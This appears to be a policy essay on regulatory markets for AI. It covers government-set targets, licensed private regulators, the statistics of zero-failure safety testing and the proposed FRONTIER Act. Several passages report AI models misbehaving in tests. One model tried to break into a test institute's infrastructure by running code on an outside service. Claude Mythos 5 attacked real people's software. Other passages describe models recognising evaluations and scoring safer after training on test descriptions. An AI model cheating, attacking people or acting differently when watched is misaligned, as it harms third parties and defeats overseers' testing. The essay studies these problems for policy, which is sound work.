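# Government-set targets for private AI regulators

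## What does it mean to set the target and leave the testing to others?

In a regulatory market, the government sets the safety result an industry must achieve, licenses private regulators to hold companies to that result, and requires each company to hire one of these regulators. The regulators choose their own tests and compete for the companies' business. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes this system for artificial intelligence. Gillian Hadfield is a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to hire a regulator. Parts of their design now appear in U.S. state laws and in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill before Congress.

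The target is the result the government requires. It can be a number, such as how often a bank's AI system may approve fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars. The test methods are the benchmarks, experiments and inspections that show whether a company meets the target. A private regulator, which is a licensed firm or nonprofit, chooses and applies those methods.

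### One case from start to finish

For self-driving cars, for example, the government would first set a threshold for accidents and perhaps add a principle such as maintaining public confidence in road safety. It would not specify which simulations a manufacturer should run or how the car should brake.

Private bodies then apply for licences. Each applicant must show in advance that its way of supervising car companies can keep accidents under the threshold, and that no car company controls it. A private regulator must meet these licence conditions to keep its licence as well as to gain it. The government licenses several applicants, and the law requires every car company to sign a contract with one of them. A company may choose which one and may switch later.

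Private regulators largely decide for themselves what to do next. One might demand data from the cars and use machine learning to find driving behaviour that raises the risk of a crash. It could then order the company to carry out a risk assessment, or it could change the cars' software itself. A rival regulator might rely on written rules and inspectors.

The government tracks accidents and tries to work out whether one regulator's clients are having too many. If they are, it can attach conditions to that regulator's licence, suspend it or revoke it. In banking, it could audit random samples of transactions from one regulator's clients to see how much money laundering got through.

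Such records are an imprecise measure of a regulator's performance, because the number of accidents depends partly on chance. Suppose, with invented figures, that the target allows one serious accident per million miles and that one regulator's clients drive ten million miles a year. The target then allows ten accidents a year. If accidents happen independently, a fleet whose true accident rate is exactly on target would still have fifteen or more in about one year in twelve. A government that revoked licences at fifteen would sometimes punish a competent regulator, but waiting for stronger proof would leave a poor regulator in business for longer.

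The design depends on Hadfield and Clark's claim that private regulators will compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, since all of them must meet the same target to stay licensed. That is true only to the extent that the government can tell which regulators are missing the target. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects to companies choosing their own regulators at all, which he regards as a conflict of interest, and would require developers to carry liability insurance instead.

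Hadfield and Clark's most detailed example concerns the risk that someone uses an AI model to make a biological weapon, which is much harder to measure than crashes. Here the private regulators would be red-teaming companies, which attack a model to find out what harm it can do. The government would announce a date by which developers of the most capable models must hire a licensed red-teaming company. An expert group would judge applicants for licenses against a general principle: their work must warrant "high confidence" that state-of-the-art attacks on the model would not help non-state groups produce certain toxins. The group would decide what "high confidence" and "state-of-the-art" mean and advise early applicants. It would re-examine licensed companies often at first, and add more specific requirements or metrics as the science matures.

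The expert group cannot wait for attacks and count them, so it has to assess the tests themselves by asking how good the red-teaming was. This looks more like oversight of evidence than the oversight of outcomes that Hadfield and Clark describe.

### The technical deficit and the democratic deficit

The proposal grew out of Hadfield's 2017 book *Rules for a Flat World*, which argued for private regulators across the global economy. In December 2019, Clark and Hadfield's *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* applied the idea to AI, using commercial drones as its worked example. The paper argued that public rule-making is slower than AI research, that AI companies operate across borders, and that governments have limited funds for inventing new ways to regulate. It compared the US National Science Foundation's total spending of about $6 billion in 2017 with the $16.5 billion that Google's parent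 company spent on research and development. It also rejected self-regulation as politically unaccountable.

By April 2023, Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, had arranged the argument around two failings, which the 2026 journal article keeps.

The technical deficit is a lack of usable detail. Legislators can demand that an AI system be "fair" or "robust", but they struggle to say what that means for a system's measured performance. Ordinary product rules can be more precise. Canada's rule for soft toys, for example, gives the angle of the fabric (45 degrees), the time to ignition (one second) and the distance the flame may travel (127 millimetres in seven seconds). Nobody can yet define a fair hiring system this precisely, partly because there are many statistical measures of fairness and no system can satisfy them all. Governments have mostly hoped that industry standards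 bodies would supply the detail, but Hadfield and Clark think this hope is misplaced. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, requires a business to adopt AI objectives, assess impacts and keep records, but lets it decide the technical content.

Even a detailed industry standard would not fix the democratic deficit, in which private bodies without public accountability make political choices. Most members of the committees that write international standards work for companies that will adopt them. The public usually has to pay to read the standards, and Hadfield and Clark spent about $2,500 on fourteen AI standards. They accept that private standard-setting does little harm where everyone wants the same thing. In 1836, for example, the Franklin Institute, a private body, drew up safety standards for steam boilers, which had been exploding on riverboats, and everyone wanted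 the explosions to stop. But courts and legislatures have argued for decades over what counts as discrimination by a hiring system, and a committee of engineers has no mandate to settle that question with a formula.

The democratic argument is the less secure of the two, because it depends on how much the government actually decides. People who all oppose biological weapons still disagree about how much risk to accept in exchange for a useful model, and a loosely worded target leaves whoever applies it to settle that disagreement. The FRONTIER Act's target, for example, is enough mitigation that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor applying that standard has to make the kind of value judgement that Hadfield and Clark want to keep in public hands.

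The design reduces the technical deficit but doesn't remove it. Hadfield and Clark concede that governments would still need their own experts to judge the private regulators, but they reply that watching five or ten regulators is easier than watching a thousand companies. That may be true, though a private regulator's methods could be as hard to judge as the systems it tests. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?* reports on a 2024 workshop where 33 experts tried to turn the proposal into practical steps. They found that government expertise, licensing systems and pilot projects were all lacking.

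### How the design differs from its neighbours

Several older arrangements resemble a regulatory market. They differ in who decides the result and who decides how to test for it.

| Arrangement | Who sets the required result | Who chooses the test |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed government rules | Government | Government, or a standards body acting for it |
| Self-regulation | Company or industry | Company or industry |
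| Management-based regulation | Company, in a risk plan that the law requires | Company |
| Performance-based regulation | Government | Company |
| Government-run testing | Government | Government |
| Regulatory market | Government | Licensed private regulator |

China's standard for generative AI is a good example of detailed rules. It requires developers to keep one bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first kind and at most 5 percent of the second. A developer can tell exactly whether it complies, but Hadfield and Clark point out that no one knows how these thresholds affect the quality and cost of the systems.

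Government-run testing is the more serious alternative, because it also has someone other than the company run the test. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, sometimes with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues against simply giving CAISI more money, because the necessary tests do not exist yet and licensing would draw investment and talent into inventing them. Today the best independent work comes from a few small groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate.

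Hadfield and Clark also bet on private money. They say such innovation is "just not what the public sector is good at", but offer little support for the claim. A licence also doesn't make the science easier. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to measure, and private and public testers both face that difficulty.

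Auditing causes more confusion than any of these because people use the word for two different jobs. Suppose a car company promises monthly software reviews in its published safety plan. A compliance audit checks whether the company held the reviews. An adequacy assessment evaluates whether monthly reviews, together with everything else in the plan, are enough to keep accidents under the government's threshold. A company with a weak plan can pass the compliance audit every year by following the plan. The FRONTIER Act uses both checks, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes the same distinction. It says the larger group of developers needs an auditor "merely to certify compliance", while for the very largest a licensed body judges whether the plan and safeguards are adequate.

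Licence conditions deal with a separate question, whether the tester is competent and independent. An agreement can call for outside checks without addressing that question. On 29 September 2026 the White House released an accord in which AI companies committed to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with checks of very different rigour. Avani Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter entry rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

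### From an opinion to an order

The phrase "private regulator" suggests a body that can give orders. Some can, and others can only write reports.

Credit rating agencies, which grade the risk of bonds, are a weak form of private regulator. Clark and Hadfield recount that the agencies persuaded American courts that their ratings were only opinions, protected as free speech. Yet from the 1930s, government rules barred banks from buying bonds that the agencies graded as speculative. The agencies gave no orders, but these rules gave their ratings great force, and for a long time the law required almost nothing of the agencies in return.

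Auditors of medical devices have a more formal role. Under an international programme that began full operation in 2017, a manufacturer hires one private auditor, and regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept the report. The number of participating manufacturers rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. This is a market for oversight in which governments audit the auditors, but governments also set the standards, which can be highly prescriptive. English legal services go further. A 2007 law created the Legal Services Board, which approves and supervises the bodies that regulate lawyers. Some of those bodies can license law firms or refuse them a licence.

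Clark and Hadfield wanted private regulators of AI to have powers at this stronger end, including the power to impose fines, require audits and supervision, and revoke a company's licence to operate. Current American proposals give the private regulator, which they call an independent verification organization (IVO), less power. Under the FRONTIER Act, applicants for an IVO licence must propose a procedure for prescribing corrective action when they find a deficiency. But according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, an IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary, not the IVO, has the power to suspend or restrict the model.

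In other versions, verification is voluntary. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, from Fathom, which promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs), describes a model in which AI companies opt in to earn a trusted signal and greater legal clarity. Fathom's chief executive also co-wrote *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* (Hadfield and Freedman), which argues that only government can set baselines that bind everyone. The two positions are compatible only if the legal benefits are large enough that few companies stay out. Hadfield and Clark's original design avoids this problem by requiring every company to buy regulatory services.

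These differences affect how much harm a bad test can do. If a private regulator only gives an opinion, an official can still look at the evidence and disagree, but if the regulator can approve or block a product, its mistake takes effect immediately and the government may learn of it only from the consequences.

A government may be able to control the result without controlling the test if it has independent evidence of the result. Police, hospitals and insurers record self-driving car crashes whatever the private regulator reports, and a government could use those records to catch a lenient regulator without understanding the cars' software. For biological weapons, however, most of what a government knows about the danger from a given model would come from the tests it had agreed to leave to others.

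## How does a target become a test?

Suppose a legislature requires self-driving cars to have a "reasonably low" accident rate, one of Hadfield and Clark's example targets. To determine which companies have failed to meet it, someone has to define the harm, choose a measurable proxy for it, set a threshold, draw a sample of cases and decide how much uncertainty to accept. The government makes some of these choices, and the private regulator makes the rest.

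### From a legal phrase to a pass or fail

Defining the harm is mostly the government's job. If the law doesn't define "accident", the private regulator will decide whether it means a death, an injury or a scraped bumper, and whether it includes crashes that another driver caused. A government can also define the harm too narrowly. New York City's 2021 law on AI hiring tools makes employers commission audits for differences by sex and by race or ethnicity, but not by age or disability. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, cites the law as one that seems too narrow to have changed employers' behavior much.

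The private regulator largely chooses which measurable stand-in to use. Fatal crashes are rare, so it might count hard braking, near misses or errors in simulation instead. In Hadfield and Clark's example, the private regulator sets its own thresholds for risky driving. Under the government's single number for accidents, there are therefore several private numbers for things that may lead to accidents. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, borrows the rule from medicine that a stand-in supports a claim about the real outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population that matters.

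AI models can also score well on a stand-in for the wrong reasons. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, once misconfigured a hacking test, which made it impossible to solve. The model being tested kept trying to cheat, and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's test infrastructure. A score earned that way would not have measured the skill being tested.

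The threshold is a political choice, because it determines how much harm the public must put up with. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, argue that a public authority should set both the acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which it applies, because engineering alone can't determine either. They find no number for acceptable risk in the EU's AI Act, the main American risk framework or the Council of Europe's AI treaty. New York's hiring law requires auditors to calculate how often a tool selects people from each group, but it too sets no ratio that the tool must reach.

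Hadfield and Clark would let the private regulator choose the sample, but Levy and Perl propose that the authority define the range of conditions the sample covers, with advice from developers. The choice matters because a regulator that tests cars mainly on dry motorways will find fewer accidents than one that tests them in city rain, yet both can truthfully report that they applied the government's threshold.

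A government that sets a maximum failure rate without a confidence level leaves the private regulator to decide how strong the evidence must be. Suppose the target is at most one failure in 10,000 trials, and a system fails once in exactly 10,000. The best estimate of its failure rate meets the target, but at the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 2,100. A regulator that goes by the best estimate will pass the system, while one that requires 95% confidence that the system meets the target will fail it.

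Kaur bases the burden of proof on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the model is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe, then the test should shift the odds toward safe by a factor of a hundred. Distinguishing a harm rate of 1 in 100 from half that rate would then take 915 trials without harm, and distinguishing 1 in 10,000 from half that rate would take 92,097.

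### Numbers and principles

With a numerical target, a company knows what it has to achieve, and the government can compare one private regulator's clients with another's. Setting a number also forces politicians to be open about how much harm they will tolerate, so legislators may prefer the word "reasonable". Levy and Perl compare it to setting a speed limit, which means implicitly accepting a certain number of deaths in exchange for faster travel.

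Companies can meet a numerical target without doing what the government wanted. A car company, for example, can lower its accidents per mile by sending its fleet onto motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. If the target is a principle, such as keeping accidents "reasonably low", the private regulator can refuse to give credit for easy miles. But two honest regulators can reach different verdicts on the same car, and the company chooses which of them to hire. A target that requires weighing benefits against risks, like the FRONTIER Act's, leaves even more to the regulator's judgment.

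Numerical targets work best where someone can count the harm, as with crashes or fraudulent payments. Where nobody can, a precise threshold may only hide the judgement that a principle would leave visible. A government could also combine the two by putting the principle in law and having an agency publish the numbers it currently accepts as meeting that principle.

### What 30,000 clean trials prove

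Much AI safety testing consists of trying to make a model fail and reporting that it didn't. How much this proves depends on the number of trials. If a system's true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, n is about 3/p. So if n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

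A tester therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure (29,956 by Kaur's exact figure) to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. The largest of the eight safety test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 questions. The table, based on Kaur's calculations, shows how likely a model that fails once in 10,000 trials is to pass a smaller test.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that a model failing 1 time in 10,000 passes |
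|---|---|---|
| 520 | 1 in 174 | 95% |
| 2,100 | 1 in 701 | 81% |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 3,300 | 37% |
| 29,956 | 1 in 10,000 | 5% |

Small tests are still useful for common harms. It takes only 299 clean trials to show a rate below 1 in 100, and seven of the eight test sets are big enough for that.

Good systems often fail under this rule. One with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the target rate, would get through 30,000 trials without a failure only about 22% of the time. A tester could instead allow one failure and run about 47,000 trials. But a tester can't let the company try again until it gets a clean run, because a system exactly at the limit passes 5% of the time and so has a better than even chance of passing at least once in fourteen attempts. A private regulator would have to report every run, including the abandoned ones.

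It would also have to report what it counted as a trial. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined reports of zero or near-zero results from several developers. OpenAI ran a single task repeatedly. Anthropic counted tasks and made thirty attempts at each, while Google's number of attempts varied from five to thirty. Nobody can put these counts into the formula as if they were independent trials. A reported 0% can't be interpreted without the number of trials.

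Of the assumptions behind the bound, independence is the one whose failure is easiest to miss. Test writers often produce many versions of one question, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. With 25 versions of each question and a modest correlation of 0.1 between the answers, Kaur's correction divides the number of trials by 3.4. The 30,000 trials then count as fewer than 9,000, and the bound loosens to roughly 1 in 2,900. A hundred prompts from a skilled human attacker count as a single trial if each builds on the model's last reply.

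### Unfamiliar conditions and very rare harms

The bound applies only to the kinds of cases in the sample. If the harm is concentrated in situations the tester never tried, a clean test puts no bound on how often it happens in real use. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. That comparison covers only ordinary users. The test prompts may be closer to what attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check against.

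Developers have found the same gap in practice. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff a model built for long tasks. The model behaved in unwanted ways that the existing pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited access.

Some harms are too rare to measure by sampling. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the zero-failure calculation to self-driving cars in 2016. A company would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars kill no more people per mile than human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night would take about twelve and a half years, and the company would replace the software many times before they finished.

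Levy and Perl are more optimistic. They use the example of an automatic braking system that must fail no more than once in a billion hours, a standard taken from aviation. The tester slightly distorts camera images, for instance with glare or scratches, and estimates how often the system stops recognising a pedestrian. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical formula, gives the margin of error. But for a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, the tester would need more than two billion billion images. The method also assumes that the system's confidence scores are distributed in a certain way, which is not always true, and it does not cover deliberate attacks. Levy and Perl present the example as a proof of concept and have not certified a real braking system.

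For very rare harms, Kaur recommends testing whether a determined expert can make the model do the dangerous thing at all, instead of using ever larger question sets. Suppose a team succeeds in nine attempts out of ten against dangerous models and in one out of ten against safe ones. A single failed attempt then divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. To know its success rate, the team must practise on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the resulting rate. This method suits the red-teaming companies in Hadfield and Clark's biological weapons example, and a government could make publishing the success rate a licence condition.

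### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in real use. Many of the most capable models can now tell the two apart, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

On 2 December 2026 Britain's AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which draws on its tests of models before their release. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives the main figures. In 96% of runs in one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts. These results show that the models were suspicious, but do not by themselves show that they behaved differently as a result.

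Testers usually detect suspicion by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but another of the institute's experiments suggests that this method will become less reliable. Researchers gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed only six-minute problems. A model that can work out this much without writing could presumably also conclude that it is in a test and leave no written sign of it. The accompanying technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, concludes that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

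Anthropic examines a model's internal activity for signs of test awareness that don't appear in its written output. An investigator reviews each test transcript with tools for reading that activity, and a judge scores how far the awareness shaped what the model did. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the scores indicated an effect on a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In the post, cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. That estimate would matter more to a regulator than the frequency of the effect.

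Studies disagree about how models behave when they reason that they are being tested. The review *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which such reasoning had little effect on the answers of openly available models. It also cites experiments by Schoen and colleagues in which such reasoning made models less likely to take covert actions. Aranguri and Bloom found that it made one Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem, who artificially raised and lowered test awareness and found that both the size and the direction of the effect varied from model to model. A private regulator would therefore have to measure the effect separately for each model, because no standard correction would work for all of them.

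At least one outside tester has declined to draw a conclusion. Apollo Research examined early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and found no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model stated so often that it was being tested that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the passage from Anthropic's documentation. A licensed private regulator would find it harder to decline to draw a conclusion when its client wants a certificate.

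Bad behaviour in a test is informative even when the model suspects it is being tested. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during one of AISI's tests, and often justified this by reasoning that the people were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often attacked even in versions where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes that nothing is real. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because even 30,000 clean trials on a suspicious model mainly show how it behaves when it suspects a test.

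A private regulator that publishes its test methods, so that the government and the public can judge them, may also be adding them to the next model's training data. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that models trained on documents describing how safety tests work later scored as safer, without ever mentioning that they were in a test. One solution is to publish a test's design but keep the questions secret.

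### The record of regulation by results

Governments have set required results in many industries and let companies choose the methods, and Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has studied how well this works. *Performance-Based Regulation* (2003), which he wrote with Jennifer Nash and Todd Olmstead, sets out the case for it, which is that companies can look for the cheapest way to reach the result and can adopt a new technology without waiting for officials to rewrite a rule. A rule that prescribes a device gives nobody a reason to invent a better one. The same argument applies to the tests in a regulatory market. If someone discovers a better way to attack an AI model, a private regulator can start using it the following week. The approach works only where the authority can measure the result at a reasonable cost, and two well-known failures show what happens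 when it can't or doesn't.

New Zealand replaced its detailed building rules with required results in the early 1990s. Exterior walls, for example, had to keep out water that could cause "undue dampness" or damage. A builder could follow an officially accepted design or persuade the local council that a different one would work. Private certifiers competed with the councils to approve designs. Builders put up tens of thousands of houses with plaster-like cladding, often over untreated timber, and water got behind the cladding and rotted the frames. In 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that about 42,000 homes were affected, at a total cost of NZ$11.3 billion.

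The political scientist Peter May, in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003), blamed the failure on weak accountability. The system gave builders and certifiers flexibility but no dependable way to hold them to the result. The timing made this worse, because certifiers approved walls within months and the rot took years to show. Performance rules weren't the only problem, since a conventional timber standard had also permitted the untreated frames. The closest parallel in AI is a loosely worded principle that paid assessors apply to a harm that appears long after approval.

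American law set a precise limit on the nitrogen oxides that a diesel car could emit per mile, and officials tested cars against it in a laboratory, on rollers. From 2009 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the full emission controls only then. Researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in two of the cars, drove them on ordinary roads and found emissions of 5 to 35 times the limit. In *The Law of the Test* (2017), Coglianese and Nash note that American officials had already caught makers of truck engines in a similar scheme in the 1990s, and conclude that a performance rule can be no better than the test used to enforce it.

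Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software deliberately, and prosecutors could punish them for it. An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so the threat of punishment does less to prevent it. Measuring again in ordinary use, which worked on Volkswagen, is still possible wherever someone can observe the harm.

### Changing the test without moving the target

Test methods for AI go out of date quickly, and each new one is a chance to change the target unnoticed. At present, developers set and revise many thresholds themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, lists updated thresholds for two dangers, automating AI research and developing new biological and chemical weapons. An update may tighten or loosen a threshold, and there may be good reasons for either. Under a government-set target, the company would have to persuade a public authority before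 making the change.

Levy and Perl propose that testers examine each updated system against the same failure rate and the same range of conditions as before, so that the target stays fixed while the product changes. Keeping the target fixed is harder when the test method changes too. If a new kind of attack makes a previously approved model fail, the target is still the same, but the old test missed that the model never met it. A change in scoring, however, can change the target even though the number stays the same. If a new automated judge also counts borderline answers as harmful, "fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmful answers" becomes a stricter rule. A private regulator can check for this by running the old and new methods on the same models, and by having the new judge score stored answers from earlier tests.

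Europe faced this problem after the Volkswagen affair. The European Commission added road tests for new diesel cars, but allowed them to emit 2.1 times the legal limit of 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the road, partly because portable instruments are less exact than laboratory ones. Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued. In 2018 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had in effect changed a limit that only the legislature could change. A higher court overturned that judgment in 2022 because the cities had no right to bring the case, and did not decide whether the allowance was a correction to the test or a weaker target.

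## What would the federal FRONTIER Act leave to private regulators?

The FRONTIER Act would write a safety target for AI into American law and let licensed private regulators propose the tests. Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, with two more members of each party. The House sent it to two committees that day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of early September. On 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it has not passed both chambers by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

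The bill is a much reduced version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June that ran to nearly 300 pages and also covered jobs, education and cybersecurity. Critics mostly attacked the draft's clause that would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models. More than 200 state legislators signed a letter against it, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. The sponsors narrowed that clause, dropped most of the other subjects and rewrote the rules for private regulators. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI had called the draft "net-negative as written", but he called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

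### Which companies need which check

The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. A developer's duties depend on its size over the previous three years.

| Developer | Size over three years | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | None |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Annual compliance audit |
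| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Annual compliance audit, plus continuing adequacy assessment by a licensed IVO |

Every frontier developer, whatever its size, must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

Under the June draft, a licensed IVO would have done both checks, twice a year, for any frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million. The bill exempts some of those companies from the adequacy assessment. A company with annual revenue of $1 billion would take in only $3 billion over three years, so it would need at most a compliance audit. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026), Rep. Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, defends the narrow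 reach as a way to spare smaller innovators unnecessary red tape.

The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, finds two gaps in these thresholds. First, the adequacy assessment applies only to companies that meet both the revenue and spending thresholds, so a research venture could spend well over $10 billion and avoid it by having nothing to sell yet. Second, the government may raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so a developer that found a way to train a dangerous model with less computing power could fall outside the law altogether.

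Large and very large developers must write, publish and follow a safety plan, which the bill calls a frontier AI framework. The plan must explain how the company sets its risk thresholds, protects its models from theft, decides whether to release them and responds to incidents. Once a year, an outside auditor checks whether the company has followed the plan. The auditor must have demonstrated competence but doesn't need a licence. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The company may make the auditor work on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

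A company that breaks its own safety plan would risk a penalty of up to $1 million a day, which gives it a reason to promise little. To counter this, a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety plans and would review them every year. Rep. Trahan's office says the plans would have to meet those minimums. But the section that requires companies to write plans doesn't mention the minimums, and its penalties cover only violations of that section. The sponsors could fix this by adding one sentence to the section that requires plans to meet the minimums.

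For the very large developers, the bill divides the decisions as follows.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| What result to require | Congress |
| What every safety plan must at least contain | Under Secretary |
| Which risk thresholds the plan uses | Developer |
| Whether the developer follows its plan | Auditor |
| How to test whether the plan and safeguards are good enough | IVO proposes, Under Secretary approves |
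| Whether they are good enough | IVO |
| Whether to release the model | Developer |
| Whether to suspend or restrict it in an emergency | Secretary of Commerce |
| Whether an IVO gains or keeps its licence | Under Secretary |

### How much risk the benefits can justify

The target covers only catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come about in one of three ways. The model might give someone help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. It might, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it might evade the control of its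 developer or user. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the June draft had no single-incident condition. Under the bill, an AI system that stole $1,000 from each of two million people might fall outside the definition if each theft counts as a separate incident.

The balance of benefits against this risk, which the bill calls "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", must reflect the probability and magnitude of both.

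The simplest way to apply this balance is to compare expected values. Let B be the value of the anticipated benefits, L the loss if a catastrophe happens, and p the probability of the catastrophe with the safeguards in place. The benefits outweigh the risk when B > p × L, or p < B/L. With benefits of $50 billion and a possible loss of $1 trillion, the balance would tolerate any probability of catastrophe below 50/1,000, or 5%.

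The bill doesn't prescribe such a sum. It puts no money value on a life, and it lets an IVO give disasters extra weight. But an IVO still has to compare benefits with possible losses somehow, and the result will depend heavily on what it counts as a benefit. The table uses invented figures for a single model, with the possible loss fixed at $1 trillion.

| What counts as a benefit | Value | Limit on the probability of disaster |
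|---|---|---|
| Only what the model adds to models already on sale | $5 billion | 0.5% |
| Everything people use the model for | $50 billion | 5% |
| The same, plus medical discoveries the developer hopes for | $200 billion | 20% |

The model and its safeguards are identical in all three rows, and each way of counting fits the bill's wording.

The sum gives disturbing results when lives are at stake. If an IVO valued a life at $10 million, benefits of $50 billion would balance 5,000 deaths, about a hundred times the number that makes an incident catastrophic. An IVO could refuse to trade lives for revenue, but the definition doesn't require it to.

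The target also does not require cheap precautions if a model meets it without them. Suppose a model worth $50 billion has a 4% chance of causing the trillion-dollar disaster, and a $1 million safeguard would cut that to 1%. The safeguard would reduce the expected loss by $30 billion, so an ordinary cost-benefit test of the safeguard itself would require it. But the model meets the target without the safeguard, and the IVO only has to recommend corrective actions that are necessary to meet the target.

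The target also applies to each model separately. If five developers each released a model at the 5% limit, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 23%. The benefits would be larger too, but no IVO would have to consider whether the public accepts the combined risk.

Under the June draft, IVOs were to judge mitigation separately for each category of catastrophic risk, whereas the bill requires one overall judgement. An overall judgement can be stricter. For example, three risks with expected losses of $20 billion each would pass separately against benefits of $50 billion, but fail together. But a single verdict may not show that a developer has strong protection against biological weapons and weak protection against loss of control.

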